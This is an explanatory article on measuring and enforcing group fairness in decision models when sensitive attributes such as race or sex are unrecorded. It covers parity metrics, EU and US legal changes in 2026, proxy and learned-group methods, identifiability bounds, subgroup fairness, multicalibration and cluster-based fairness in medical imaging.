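# Learning Group Partitions for Fairness Without Sensitive Attributes

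## Group fairness when sensitive attributes are missing

Group fairness, the most widely used branch of algorithmic fairness, compares how a decision system treats groups of people who differ in a sensitive attribute, meaning a characteristic such as race, sex or age across which unequal treatment is a concern. This comparison requires a record of the attribute, which many organisations don't have. Researchers have therefore built methods that use whatever other data exist to learn a partition, which assigns each person to exactly one group. The fairness calculation then uses these learned groups in place of men and women, or of racial groups.

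### Measuring gaps between known groups

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide which loan applications to approve. The bank knows each applicant's income, existing debt, years in the current job and postcode. The model uses these features to predict the outcome, which is whether the applicant repays, and the bank approves everyone who is predicted to repay. Suppose also that 100 men and 100 women apply, and that we know whether each of them would repay a loan (a real bank learns this only for the loans it makes). Sex is the sensitive attribute, and men and women are the groups.

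| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 60 | 50 |
| Would repay, and approved | 48 | 30 |
| Would default | 40 | 50 |
| Would default, but approved | 12 | 10 |

Write $s$ for the group, $y=1$ for repayment and $\hat{y}=1$ for approval. Demographic parity means equal rates of positive decisions across groups. Ni, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness without Sensitive Attributes via Knowledge Sharing*, measure the departure from it as a simple difference:

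$$\Delta_{DP} = P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=\text{men}) - P(\hat{y}=1 \mid s=\text{women}) = 0.60 - 0.40 = 0.20$$

Equalized odds takes the outcome into account. It requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, and that people who would default do too. Ni and colleagues average the two differences:

$$\Delta_{EO} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\tfrac{48}{60} - \tfrac{30}{50}\right| + \tfrac{1}{2}\left|\tfrac{12}{40} - \tfrac{10}{50}\right| = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.10) = 0.15$$

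The accuracy gap compares how often the model is right. It is right about 76 men (48 good loans made, 28 bad ones refused) and 70 women, so

$$\Delta_{acc} = |0.76 - 0.70| = 0.06$$

All three are parity gaps, which are differences between groups in a chosen rate, and eliminating one can leave another in place. If the bank approved 80% of the women who would repay and 30% of those who would default, the same rates it uses for men, equalized odds would hold. But fewer women than men in this example would repay, so the bank would approve 55 women and 60 men, and demographic parity would still fail.

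Other goals do not ask for equality at all. A worst-group goal is to reduce the error of whichever group the model serves worst:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g$ for its average error in group $g$. In the example the worst-group loss is 0.30, the women's error rate. A new model that errs on 30% of men and 30% of women closes the accuracy gap and helps nobody. One that errs on 18% of men and 26% of women widens the gap to eight points, yet it is better for both groups and better by the worst-group standard.

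The literature does not always distinguish between improving outcomes for the worst-off group and equalising outcomes across groups. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey by Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), traces worst-group fairness to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged. But its formula minimises the variance of average utility across groups, so if utility is accuracy, a model that errs on 30% of every group gets a perfect score. The survey also warns that the "least advantaged" group a classifier finds may consist mainly of cases it misclassifies, including outliers, and contain no disadvantaged community.

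Preference goals apply when the bank trains decoupled classifiers, one for each group, instead of a pooled classifier for everyone. They require that each group prefer its own classifier. Later work splits this requirement into rationality (no group would do better under the pooled classifier) and envy-freeness (no group would do better under another group's classifier). The bank may meet both conditions and still approve men and women at very different rates.

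### Why the attribute is missing

Sensitive attributes are often missing because nobody asked for them. *A Survey on Fairness Without Demographics* (Kenfack, Kahou and Aïvodji, 2024) gives the example of a service that never requested its users' gender. When an organisation does ask, people may decline. The same paper describes credit card companies that make the demographic questions optional and get answers from only a few customers. Wang and colleagues mention job applicants who conceal their gender in fields dominated by the other gender because they fear discrimination, and cite a finding that 14% of teenage users share a complete profile on Meta's platforms. These refusals are unlikely to be random, so the people who answer may not represent the rest.

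The law explains many of the remaining cases in which sensitive attributes are missing. In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders from asking about an applicant's race, colour, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction. Guidance from the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, titled *Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, lists exceptions, including self-tests and monitoring required by other rules. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the processing of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religious belief, political opinion and health, but not sex or age. A European bank therefore faces different legal limits on recording its applicants' ethnicity than on recording their sex.

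### The law in late 2026

Article 10(5) of the EU's 2024 AI Act made an exception to the GDPR's restriction. It allowed companies that develop high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness count as high-risk. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that paragraph with a broader Article 4a, and the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

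Article 4a extends the permission to deployers, the organisations that use a system, and to providers and deployers of AI systems outside the high-risk class. A bank that buys its scoring model from a supplier can now rely on the exception itself. The same strict conditions apply to all of them. An organisation can use the exception only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective. It must pseudonymise and secure the records, limit and document access, and keep them from other parties. It must also document why it needed the records, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first. The EU's data protection bodies had recommended in a joint opinion of January 2026, reported by the National Law Review, that the processing remain strictly necessary and subject to robust safeguards.

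Because of the condition about other data, a bank would have no ground under Article 4a for processing applicants' ethnicity if it could find the bias effectively using groups learned from ordinary features. If learned groups miss the bias, that helps to show that the sensitive data are necessary. No ruling has yet settled how much evidence an organisation needs either way.

The exception in Article 4a is optional, and the article expressly creates no obligation to look for bias for deployers or for systems outside the high-risk class. Providers of high-risk systems must examine their data for bias, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for systems such as credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The article also does not oblige applicants to disclose their ethnicity to a bank. Separate amendments to the GDPR are still pending. Rudl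 (2026), in netzpolitik.org's collection *Digitaler Omnibus*, reported in October that the member states had agreed their negotiating position.

In the United States, a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau rule in effect since 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Under that test, a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking policy that did more harm to one group, whatever the lender's intent. The law firm does not list the general ban on asking about race or sex among the changed provisions. So lenders still mostly lack the data, and under this regulation they now have less reason to want them. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending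 Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an announcement from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such suit.

### Why deleting the attribute is not enough

Fairness through unawareness means withholding attributes such as sex or race from a model in the hope that it then cannot discriminate by them. Wang and colleagues distinguish this from the case where the data are truly missing. A bank that only withholds the attributes from its model can still use its records of them to check the results. Most experiments in this field check results this way, so a bank without those records cannot repeat the check.

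The hope fails because other features carry the same information. In the example that Kenfack and colleagues use, people of the same origin tend to live in the same neighbourhoods, so a postcode acts as a proxy for race even when race is not recorded. In *Towards Fair Classifiers Without Sensitive Attributes*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2022) prove that if a feature has correlation $\cos\alpha$ with the sensitive attribute and $\cos\beta$ with the model's prediction, the correlation between attribute and prediction must lie between $\cos(\alpha+\beta)$ and $\cos(\alpha-\beta)$. With correlations of 0.9 and 0.8, that range runs from about 0.46 to 0.98, so the prediction must be positively correlated with the attribute even though the model never saw it. With 0.5 and 0.5, it runs from −0.5 to 1, so the correlation could be positive, negative or zero.

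Zhao and colleagues base their remedy, FairRF, on the theorem. It trains a classifier to keep its predictions uncorrelated with features that experts have linked to the sensitive attribute. The same arithmetic limits the method. If a proxy correlates at 0.9 with the attribute, predictions that have zero correlation with the proxy can still have a correlation of up to 0.44 with the attribute.

Bias can also enter through the recorded outcomes, and deleting the sensitive attribute doesn't change those. Ni and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, without race on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will reoffend. The model's error rates for the two racial groups differed by at most 13 percentage points on predictions made with less than 60% confidence, but by 35 to 37 points on those made with more than 80% confidence. Ni and colleagues suspect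 that the labels are biased and that a model that fits them closely learns their bias too.

Both studies concern models that predict an outcome. *SOMtime the World Ain't Fair* (Bingham, Arussy and Aran, 2026) gives the demonstration most relevant to learned groups, and it uses no outcome. Its method, SOMtime, uses a self-organising map, which is a grid of artificial "typical records". The algorithm matches each person to the nearest typical record, then shifts that record and its neighbours on the grid a little towards the person. After many repetitions, similar people sit close together on the grid. Each person gets three coordinates, two for the position on the grid and one for the distance from the matched record.

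Bingham and colleagues ran the map on answers to 22 World Values Survey questions about ethics and morals from five countries, withholding age. They also used US census records, after removing every column that correlated above 0.3 with the attribute under study. The strongest remaining correlation with age was 0.27. Even so, the distance coordinate combined many weak signals to reach a rank correlation with age of 0.52 to 0.85 in the five countries and 0.83 in the census data. Its rank correlation with income was 0.69.

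They then derive what this implies for groups. If a coordinate with standard deviation $\sigma$ has correlation $r$ with a two-valued attribute that a share $p$ of people have, the two groups' averages on that coordinate differ by

$$\frac{|r|\,\sigma}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

If a coordinate has a correlation of $r=0.8$ with age group and the two groups are of equal size, their averages on it differ by 1.6 standard deviations. Cutting along such a coordinate to form clusters is likely to separate old from young unintentionally. Bingham and colleagues state that any such cut gives at least one cluster with an uneven mix. This is slightly too strong, because different averages guarantee an uneven mix only for some cut-off points.

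It is less clear how much of this applies to ordinary clustering. Five other common techniques for compressing data reached at most 0.44 on the same tasks, even with the best combination of their coordinates, and several were near zero. The study covers attributes with a natural order, such as age and income, but not race or gender. It shows that groups formed without an attribute can closely match it, but does not show that a given method's groups will.

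### Predicting the attribute or discovering groups

An organisation without the sensitive attribute can try to estimate each applicant's sex or ethnicity from other information with a second model. The auditor then computes the usual gaps from these estimates. Wang and colleagues caution that a weak proxy may understate or overstate the bias. In the loan example, suppose the second model mislabels 20 of the 100 men and 20 of the 100 women. If these errors are unrelated to the bank's decisions, the measured approval gap shrinks from 20 points to 12. If the model relies on income and mislabels 20 approved women and 20 refused men, the gap grows to 60 points, even though the model's error rate is the same.

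Partial or aggregate records can also help. Some applicants may have stated their sex, or a related dataset may contain it. Kenfack and colleagues review methods that use such partial records to infer the attribute for everyone else, often by training a predictor on them. Aggregate records require no individual labels. A statistical office may be able to report the make-up of a group without identifying its members, and an audit of Dutch student grants could check its findings against official statistics in this way.

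Proxy-free group discovery forms groups without estimating the sensitive attribute. The bank might cluster its 200 applicants by income, debt, job history and postcode, find a group of young tenants with short careers, and compare that group's approval rate with the others'. The features still correlate with sex to some unknown degree, so the groups may contain information about sex even though the procedure never estimates it.

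Wang and colleagues use the term "proxy fairness" for both predicted attributes and automatically inferred groups, but only predicted attributes can be checked against a true value. For example, a sample of applicants who state their sex is enough to estimate how often a predictor of sex is wrong. Membership of a learned group has no independent true value, because the algorithm's rule defines the group.

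That freedom is part of the appeal, because the standard attributes are not always the ones that matter. Wang and colleagues point out that age reveals little in a dataset of students who are all about the same age, and that dialect may matter most in an audit of software that flags toxic language. An algorithm that forms its own groups could find a disadvantaged set of people whom no law or survey has named. But it could also miss the people the auditor had in mind. Zhao and colleagues describe someone who wants a model to be fair by gender but gets clusters that follow race. With neither attribute on record, the bank cannot tell from the features alone which of the two it has found.

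## What a parity gap means when the groups are learned

A parity gap depends on the partition as well as on the model. Suppose a sensitive attribute divides 200 people into groups A and B, with 100 people each, and a model approves 70 people in A and 30 in B. An algorithm that never sees the attribute then divides the same people into two learned groups. Each contains half of A and half of B, and the approval rates for A and B stay the same inside each.

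| | Approved in A | Approved in B | Approved in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned group 1 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Learned group 2 | 35 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 50 of 100 |
| Everyone | 70 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 100 of 200 |

The gap in approval rates for the model's 200 decisions depends on how people are grouped. It is 0 between the learned groups, 40 points between the groups defined by the attribute, and 100 points if an auditor puts everyone approved in one group and everyone refused in the other.

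A partition can also follow the attribute loosely. Suppose learned group 1 has 80 members of A and 20 of B, learned group 2 has the reverse, and the model still approves 70% of A and 30% of B in each. Group 1 then has 56 + 6 = 62 approvals and group 2 has 14 + 24 = 38, so the gap is 24 points. That is the 40-point gap between A and B multiplied by 0.6, the difference between the 80% of A and the 20% of B that fall in group 1. An auditor who sees only the 24-point gap doesn't know the multiplier, and it changes from case to case. *Fairness without Demographics through Shared Latent Space-Based Debiasing* (Islam, Chen and Cai, 2024) cites earlier work in which the match between clusters and protected groups varied greatly with the data.

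### Two parts of the hidden gap

Call the difference between A's and B's approval rates the hidden gap, since a bank without the attribute cannot see it. Write $q(k|s)$ for the share of attribute group $s$ that falls in learned group $k$, and $r(k,s)$ for the approval rate among those people. The overall rate for A is the average of its rates in the learned groups, weighted by where its members are, and the same holds for B:

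$$P(\hat{y}=1 \mid A)=\sum_k q(k|A)\,r(k,A), \qquad P(\hat{y}=1 \mid B)=\sum_k q(k|B)\,r(k,B)$$

Now subtract the second from the first, and both add and subtract $\sum_k q(k|A)\,r(k,B)$. This is the rate B would have if its members were spread over the learned groups in the way A's are. The result is

$$\text{hidden gap}=\sum_k q(k|A)\,\big[r(k,A)-r(k,B)\big]+\sum_k \big[q(k|A)-q(k|B)\big]\,r(k,B)$$

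The first term is a weighted average of the differences between A and B within each learned group, so it cannot exceed the largest of them (the next section covers such worst-cluster bounds). In the 200-person example, it equals 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.40, which is the whole hidden gap.

The second term compares where the members of A and B are. It is zero in the example because both are spread evenly over the learned groups. It would account for everything if the model treated A and B alike inside each learned group but approved 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, with 80% of A and 20% of B in group 1. The hidden gap would then be 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. (Weighting the first term by B's shares instead of A's can divide the total differently, but the total stays the same.)

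Suppose a developer has equalised approval rates across the learned groups, so that each group's rate is $c$. If every learned group contains only members of A or only members of B, the hidden gap is zero, because the overall rates for A and B are both averages of group rates that all equal $c$. (The two-term formula doesn't apply here, because $r(k,B)$ has no value in a group without members of B.) The hidden gap is also zero if the model approves A and B at the same rate within every learned group.

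In a mixed group, though, a rate of $c$ fixes only the weighted average of A's rate and B's rate, so even a little mixing can hide a gap. Suppose learned group 1 has 90 members of A and 10 of B, learned group 2 has 10 of A and 90 of B, and the model approves 50 people in each. In the worst case for B, all 50 approvals in group 1 go to members of A, and the 50 in group 2 go to its 10 members of A and 40 of its members of B. A then has 60 approvals out of 100 members and B has 40 out of 100, so the hidden gap is 20 points even though the learned gap is zero.

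An auditor would get the same two groups from a predictor of the attribute that is correct for 90% of people. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves by counterexample that parity across groups defined by each person's most likely attribute value does not, in general, guarantee parity across groups defined by the true value.

### Why features and decisions leave the gap open

A bank that holds only features and decisions cannot calculate the hidden gap. Its file on the 200 people records 100 approvals. Even if the bank knows from another source that half of its applicants belong to A, the approved applicants could be all the members of A or all the members of B, so the hidden gap could be anywhere from −100 to 100 percentage points. Adding more applicants to the file would not solve this, because their group membership would also be missing.

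*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) shows that the problem usually remains when the auditor has a second source. In its setting, one dataset links features to decisions and another, such as a census, links features to the attribute, but the individual rows of the two can't be matched. If learned groups were the link, the auditor would know that the model approved 50 of the 100 people in learned group 1, and that 50 of the 100 belong to A. If the model approved $x$ members of A, it refused 50 − $x$ members of A, approved 50 − $x$ members of B and refused $x$ members of B. Every $x$ from 0 to 50 fits, because there are four unknown counts and only three independent facts about them.

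For an attribute with two values, Kallus and colleagues prove that the gap is identifiable only if the shared features determine either the attribute or the decision for nearly everyone in the population. Otherwise, different values of the gap fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data. The condition is also sufficient, so an auditor whose census contained every feature the model uses could run the model on the census records and calculate the gap. Real data sources tend to share only a few variables, such as surname and location.

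An unidentifiable gap can still have limits. If learned group $k$ has approval rate $p_k$ and a share $\pi_k$ of its people belong to A, the share who both belong to A and get approved must satisfy

$$\max(0,\;p_k+\pi_k-1)\;\le\;P(A,\,\hat{y}=1 \mid k)\;\le\;\min(p_k,\;\pi_k)$$

The sum of the lower limits over the learned groups, weighted by size, is the fewest approvals A can have, and the same sum of the upper limits is the most. The total number of approvals is known, so each extreme also fixes the number for B. For two learned groups of 100 people, with 100 members of A in all, the results are as follows.

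| A's share of groups 1 and 2 | Approval rate in both groups | Possible hidden gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 50% | −100 to 100 |
| 50% and 50% | 90% | −20 to 20 |
| 90% and 10% | 50% | −20 to 20 |
| 100% and 0% | 50% | 0 |

The learned gap is zero in every row. The range narrows when the learned groups are purer or when the model makes the same decision for almost everyone.

### Assumptions and outside data

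An auditor can get a single number by assuming that, within each learned group, decisions are independent of the attribute. This sets the first term of the decomposition to zero. In the 200-person example, it gives a hidden gap of 0 when the true one is 40 points, because the assumption rules out the difference the auditor is looking for. Kallus and colleagues consider the assumption unrealistic when datasets share only a few variables, as they usually do.

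Regulators have nevertheless relied on estimates from proxies. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) uses a person's surname and address to estimate the probability that they belong to each race. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers. Kallus and colleagues cite two studies of mortgage data in which using imputed race tended to overstate the true disparity.

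They tested their bounds on US mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, which record race. They used about 14,900 applications, with the race labels removed, as the lender's file, and estimated the link between race and the applicant's county or income from the full records. Every interval contained the true gap in approval rates, but all were fairly wide and included zero. Sampling error was small, so adding more applications to the file would have narrowed the intervals little. Combining income with county barely improved on county alone.

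A weaker assumption is that people with similar incomes have a similar relationship between race and approval. Under the strictest version of it that the data allowed, Kallus and colleagues found that the White approval rate was either above the Black rate or about equal to it, but the size of any difference remained unclear. They got small intervals with better proxies in data on 4,891 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin, where they used genetic variants that are informative about both race and the right dose.

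*Beyond Internal Data* (Ramineni, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to a bank that knows applicants' savings and occupation and a census that records occupation and ethnicity. The method lists the joint distributions that fit both sources and calculates the gap under each. In 25,000 simulated cases, the resulting range always contained the true value. The average over the range had a mean error of only 0.2 points, but errors in opposite directions cancel in that mean. The errors had a spread of about 15 points, which is closer to what an auditor examining one bank should expect. The experiments used three two-valued variables, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of variables.

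Another approach is to estimate the link from a different population. Islam and colleagues train an estimator of the attribute on a dataset that records it, then adapt the estimator to a dataset that does not, for example from public mortgage data to a bank's data on card fraud. This assumes that the features are related to the attribute in similar ways in both datasets, which the bank cannot check with its own data. The most direct remedy is to record both the attribute and the decision for a sample of the bank's applicants. If the sample is representative, the bank can use it to estimate the hidden gap with ordinary sampling error and without learned groups.

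### Finding a disparity and repairing one

An auditor looking for a problem searches for the partition with the largest gap, while a developer fixing a problem takes a partition as given and changes the decisions until the gap across it closes. Both may use the same groups, but the resulting evidence is different.

The search for groups needs limits, because any model that approves some people and refuses others has a gap of 100 points between those two groups. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) make the same point about errors in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*: anyone could accuse an imperfect classifier of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. The auditor should therefore define groups by people's features, not by the model's decisions or errors. The auditor should also check the worst group on people who weren't used in the search, because searching for the largest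 gap produces false findings (see the later section on Dutch student grants). A gap that also appears in this check is a real difference in how the model treats people in that group, but it may not be unjust or related to a sensitive attribute.

Closing a gap between learned groups can do harm by opening one between the hidden groups. Suppose learned group 1 has 80 members of hidden group A and 20 of hidden group B, and the model approves 40 from A and 20 from B. Learned group 2 has 20 members of A and 80 of B, and the model approves 10 from A and 30 from B. A and B each have 50 approvals out of 100 members, so there is no gap between them, but the approval rates of the learned groups are 60% and 40%. To equalise those rates, the developer withdraws the 10 weakest approvals in group 1 and approves the 10 strongest refusals in group 2. If the withdrawn approvals all belong to A and the new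 ones all belong to B, A ends with 40 approvals and B with 60, a gap of 20 points.

Methods that aim to help the worst-served learned group still need to be checked against the sensitive attribute. In experiments by Islam and colleagues, such methods frequently failed tests of demographic parity. They also failed the 80% rule, a US employment guideline under which each group's selection rate should be at least four fifths of the highest group's.

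A small gap is not evidence about the model if the groups were chosen to make the gap small. Anyone with the list of decisions can divide the approved and the refused evenly between two groups, which makes the gap zero however the model made its decisions. A random split also tends to produce a small gap. If the auditor splits the 200 people at random into two groups of 100, the gap will be six points or less about two-thirds of the time. A small gap is informative only if the groups were chosen without regard to it, or if a thorough search for groups with a large gap found none.

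### Subgroup fairness

A model satisfies subgroup fairness only if that search fails. The model must give roughly equal treatment to every group defined by a large class of simple rules, not only to the groups in one partition. The groups can overlap, so one person may belong to thousands of them.

Kearns and colleagues motivate the idea with a population split evenly by race (black or white) and, independently, by sex. A classifier approves all black men and all white women and nobody else. It approves half of each sex and half of each race, yet it refuses every black woman. They call this fairness gerrymandering. The pattern also occurs outside invented examples. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes follow-up experiments in which common fairness algorithms frequently met the test for single attributes but substantially failed it for combinations.

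Their definition uses a class $\mathcal{G}$ of rules, where $g(x)=1$ means that a person with attributes $x$ belongs to group $g$. A model satisfies $\gamma$-statistical parity subgroup fairness if every $g$ in $\mathcal{G}$ meets the condition

$$P(g(x)=1)\cdot\big|P(\hat{y}=1)-P(\hat{y}=1 \mid g(x)=1)\big|\;\le\;\gamma$$

The first factor is the group's share of the population, and the second is the difference between its approval rate and the overall rate. Group B in the 200-person example scores 0.5 × |0.5 − 0.3| = 0.10. A group with 2% of the population scores 0.01 even if the model refuses all of its members, so a limit of $\gamma=0.01$ would allow that.

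The weighting by size reflects what data can establish. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates how many refusals a group needs before the disparity becomes statistically significant, for each group size and overall refusal rate. If a model refuses 80% of all people, 13 refusals out of 13 are not significant at the 5% level in a simple binomial test, but 14 out of 14 are. Real mistreatment of a very small group can therefore go unproven.

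Any one large group is easy to measure, but checking them all is hard because 20 yes-or-no attributes already allow more than a million combinations. Kearns and colleagues prove that finding a violation is equivalent to weak agnostic learning, the task of finding a rule in $\mathcal{G}$ that predicts a set of labels somewhat better than guessing. Here the labels are the model's own decisions. If a group has an unusual approval rate, membership in it helps predict who gets approved. Conversely, a rule that predicts approvals must mark out a group with an unusual rate. In the 200-person example, guessing "approved" for A and "refused" for B is right 140 times out of 200.

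Weak agnostic learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules, so auditing is too. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) extends this to especially simple rules, which select everyone whose weighted sum of features is above zero, when the features follow independent bell curves. If Learning With Errors, a standard problem in cryptography, is as hard as experts believe, no efficient algorithm can guarantee to find a group whose score is even a modest fraction of the worst group's.

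These results concern guarantees over all possible data, and ordinary datasets may be easier. Kearns and colleagues set up a game in which a learner proposes a classifier, an auditor looks for the group the classifier treats worst, and the learner adjusts. Using plain regression as the auditor, they approximately equalised false positive rates across all groups that a linear rule over 18 protected attributes could define in a dataset on crime in US communities. But regression is only a heuristic auditor, so it may miss a violation that exists.

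Němeček, Kozdoba and colleagues (2026), in *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization*, avoid that doubt by using a solver that can find the worst group with certainty, though its running time can grow exponentially. The solver finds a classifier, and a second search finds the group that the classifier treats most unfairly. If the unfairness exceeds the limit, they add that group as a constraint and run the solver again. Often they needed to add fewer than ten groups.

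They also prefer a narrower class of groups than Kearns and colleagues do, limited to combinations of stated attribute values, such as white women over 60. Linear rules can define all of these groups and many more, but one linear rule can join parts of several, which makes the resulting group harder to describe and act on.

### What a class of rules can protect

Both studies define their groups by protected attributes, which a bank without those records can't do. It can use rules over income, debt and postcode instead, but then B gets protection only if some rule in the class picks out nearly the same people as B. Suppose a rule $g$ and membership of B disagree for a share $e$ of the population. The score in the definition above is the absolute value of an average over everyone, in which each group member counts for the decision (1 or 0) minus the overall approval rate, and everybody else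 counts for zero. Each disagreement can therefore shift the average only slightly, and

$$\text{score of } B\;\le\;\text{score of } g+e\cdot\max\big(P(\hat{y}=1),\,P(\hat{y}=0)\big)$$

In the earlier example, the learned groups were 90% pure and had equal approval rates of 50%. The score of $g$ is 0 and $e$ is 0.1, so B's score is at most 0.05. Because B is half of the population, its approval rate must be within 10 points of the overall rate, and the hidden gap within 20, as before. The bound is much looser for a small minority. If B is 5% of the population and the best rule misclassifies membership in B for 3% of the population, B's approval rate could still be up to 30 points from the overall rate.

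The choice of class determines who is protected. A richer class is more likely to contain a rule that tracks B, but it needs more data and is harder to search. A class that contained every possible set of people would also include the set of everyone refused.

### Multicalibration

Calibration is a related standard that applies to scores instead of decisions. A score is calibrated if it matches the frequency of the outcome. For example, about 70% of the applicants to whom a bank gives a 70% chance of repaying would repay. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) points out that a bank can satisfy this standard for a disadvantaged group by giving every member the group's average score. These scores are right on average but too low for the members who would reliably repay.

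Multicalibration requires scores to be approximately calibrated in every sufficiently large set of people that a chosen class of rules can identify. These sets need not be defined by a sensitive attribute. If a rule in the class picks out the reliable borrowers in a group, a bank can no longer give them the group's average score. The learning algorithm starts with some scores, finds a set where they are miscalibrated, corrects them there and repeats until no such set remains.

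Finding the next set to correct is again as hard as weak agnostic learning, but the resulting scores lose little accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any collection of predictors, there are multicalibrated scores whose squared error exceeds the best predictor's by less than six times the permitted calibration error. Multicalibration does need more data, however. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that, in the worst case, halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many samples if the number of groups may grow as the error shrinks. With a fixed set of groups, it takes about four times as many.

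Multicalibration does not require equal approval rates and would not by itself close the 40-point gap. If members of A repay more often than members of B, accurate scores will differ too. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend allowing such differences with the example of Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. They argue that lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi Jews to match everyone else's would serve nobody. They accept that corrective measures may be right where the recorded differences come from past discrimination, and they note that multicalibration may offer little when the qualified members of a group cannot be identified from the features.

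*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (Bharti, Clemens-Sewall et al., 2025) states that no method can guarantee multicalibration for groups whose membership is unrecorded, and derives an upper limit instead. If a predictor of group membership is wrong for a share $e$ of people, the model's calibration error in the true group exceeds its error in the predicted group by at most the smaller of $e$ and $\sqrt{\text{MSE}\cdot e}$, where MSE is the model's mean squared error. These calibration errors are weighted by group size, so they can't exceed 0.05 for a group that makes up 5% of the population. If the membership predictor is wrong for 5% of people, the limit therefore adds no information about that group unless the model's MSE is below 0.05. For a learned group, $e$ is unknown until someone records the attribute for at least a sample of people.

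## Clustering people first and equalising results across clusters

A developer without records of a sensitive attribute can cluster the data before training, then use each person's cluster number in place of sex or race in a fairness method. The bank from the earlier examples could train its model with a penalty on differences in error between clusters of applicants. The fairness method doesn't have to change, so the developer can choose among most methods designed for recorded groups.

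*No Subclass Left Behind* (2020) applied this approach to classes that contain unlabelled subclasses. It clusters a trained model's features for each case, treats the clusters as estimates of the subclasses, and then trains to improve results on the worst-performing one. Recent work in medical imaging includes a comparison with recorded demographic groups.

### Hidden cohorts in medical images

Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Demographics*, propose label-free hidden-cohort fairness (LHCF). It needs the diagnosis for each training image but no demographic labels. A pre-trained image model turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers $z$ that is similar for images of similar appearance. LHCF then fits a Gaussian mixture, which describes the embeddings as $K$ overlapping bell-shaped clouds:

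$$p(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\,\mathcal{N}(z\mid\mu_k,\Sigma_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of images in cloud $k$, $\mu_k$ is its centre and $\Sigma_k$ describes its shape. The fitting algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each image is to belong to each cloud and adjusting the clouds to fit those estimates. At the end, each image goes to its most probable cloud, so the clusters form a partition.

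More clouds always allow a closer fit, so LHCF chooses their number by the Bayesian information criterion, which charges for every parameter:

$$\text{BIC}(K)=p_K\log N-2\,\ell_K$$

$N$ is the number of images, $p_K$ the number of parameters and $\ell_K$ the log-likelihood, a measure of fit. The method selects the $K$ with the lowest value of the criterion. If embeddings had only two numbers and there were 8,000 images, another cloud would add six parameters (one for its share, two for its centre and three for its shape), so it would have to raise the log-likelihood by about 27 to be worth adding. For HAM10000, a collection of 9,948 magnified images of skin lesions, the criterion was lowest with seven clusters.

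The model then minimises its average loss plus a penalty of strength $\lambda$:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}\ell(y_i,f_\theta(x_i))+\lambda\,\ell_{\text{fair}},\qquad \ell_{\text{fair}}=\max_k R_k\quad\text{or}\quad\max_k R_k-\min_k R_k$$

where $R_k$ is the average loss in cluster $k$. The penalty is either the loss of the worst cluster or the gap between the worst cluster and the best.

Existing fairness methods can also use the clusters. FairDi, which *Fair Distillation* (2024) introduced, first trains a general model on everyone, then tunes a copy for each group purely for accuracy in that group. It then trains a single "student" model to imitate these "teachers" while keeping the gap between groups small. Under LHCF, FairDi has a teacher for each appearance cluster instead of, for example, one for men and one for women.

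### Results on recorded groups

Masroor and colleagues trained each of six methods twice, once with recorded demographic groups and once with clusters, and compared results across the recorded groups. Besides HAM10000, they used Fitzpatrick17K, which contains skin images with recorded skin types, and CMMD, which contains 5,152 mammography images with recorded ages. The task was to distinguish malignant cases from benign ones, or cancer from no cancer.

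They measured performance by AUC, the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the decision threshold moves. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malignant image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. If two malignant images score 0.8 and 0.4 and two benign ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the malignant image scores higher in three of the four malignant-benign pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. The AUC gap is the highest group AUC minus the lowest.

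AUC depends only on the order of the scores. If a model gave every woman a score 0.3 too low, the AUC among women would not change, but a clinic that referred everyone above 0.5 would miss more of their cancers. Two groups can therefore have similar AUCs but very different referral rates.

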